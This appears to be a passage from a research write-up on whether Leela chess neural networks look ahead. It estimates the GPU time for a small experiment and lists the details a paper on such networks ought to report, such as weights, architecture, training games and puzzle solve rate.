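A small version of the experiment, with two architectures and two random starts each, would take about 16 days on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. This assumes that the convolutional networks would train as fast as Monroe and colleagues' test networks, which have about 4 million weights and took roughly four days each on a single A100. The version of these test networks with smolgen solved slightly more puzzles than AlphaZero's policy. Nobody knows whether networks this small look ahead. If they do, it is more plausible that a network of AlphaZero's strength does too.

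Besides T2 and T80, Leela-CF and Maia-3 already allow a partial comparison between training on engine games and training on human games. But Maia-3 has 8 layers and Leela-CF has 15, so a difference in how far ahead they look could come from the number of layers rather than the training games. Training an 8-layer network on the engine games would remove this problem.

### What a paper should report about its network

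Much of the confusion about which results apply to which network would disappear if every paper on a Leela network reported the following:

- The full file name and a checksum (a short code computed from the file), or a download link for the exact weights.
- The type of network, its width, its number of layers and heads, how it encodes the board, and where it normalises.
- Who played the training games and with how much search, what the policy and value targets were, and whether the rescorer corrected the results.
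- How the input represents past positions. If the researchers fine-tuned the network to ignore them, the paper should give the loss, the data and the length of the fine-tuning.
- Which policy output the experiments use, and whether a temperature changes its probabilities. The engine can apply one before it searches, while Sandmann and colleagues analyse the probabilities without it.
- Whether layer and head numbers start at 0 or 1.
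- The share of the 10,000 standard puzzles that the network solves in a single pass. This allows a rough comparison with AlphaZero and would also reveal a faulty conversion.
- How many separately trained networks each experiment covers. A fine-tuned version or another saved copy from the same run doesn't count as a separate network.
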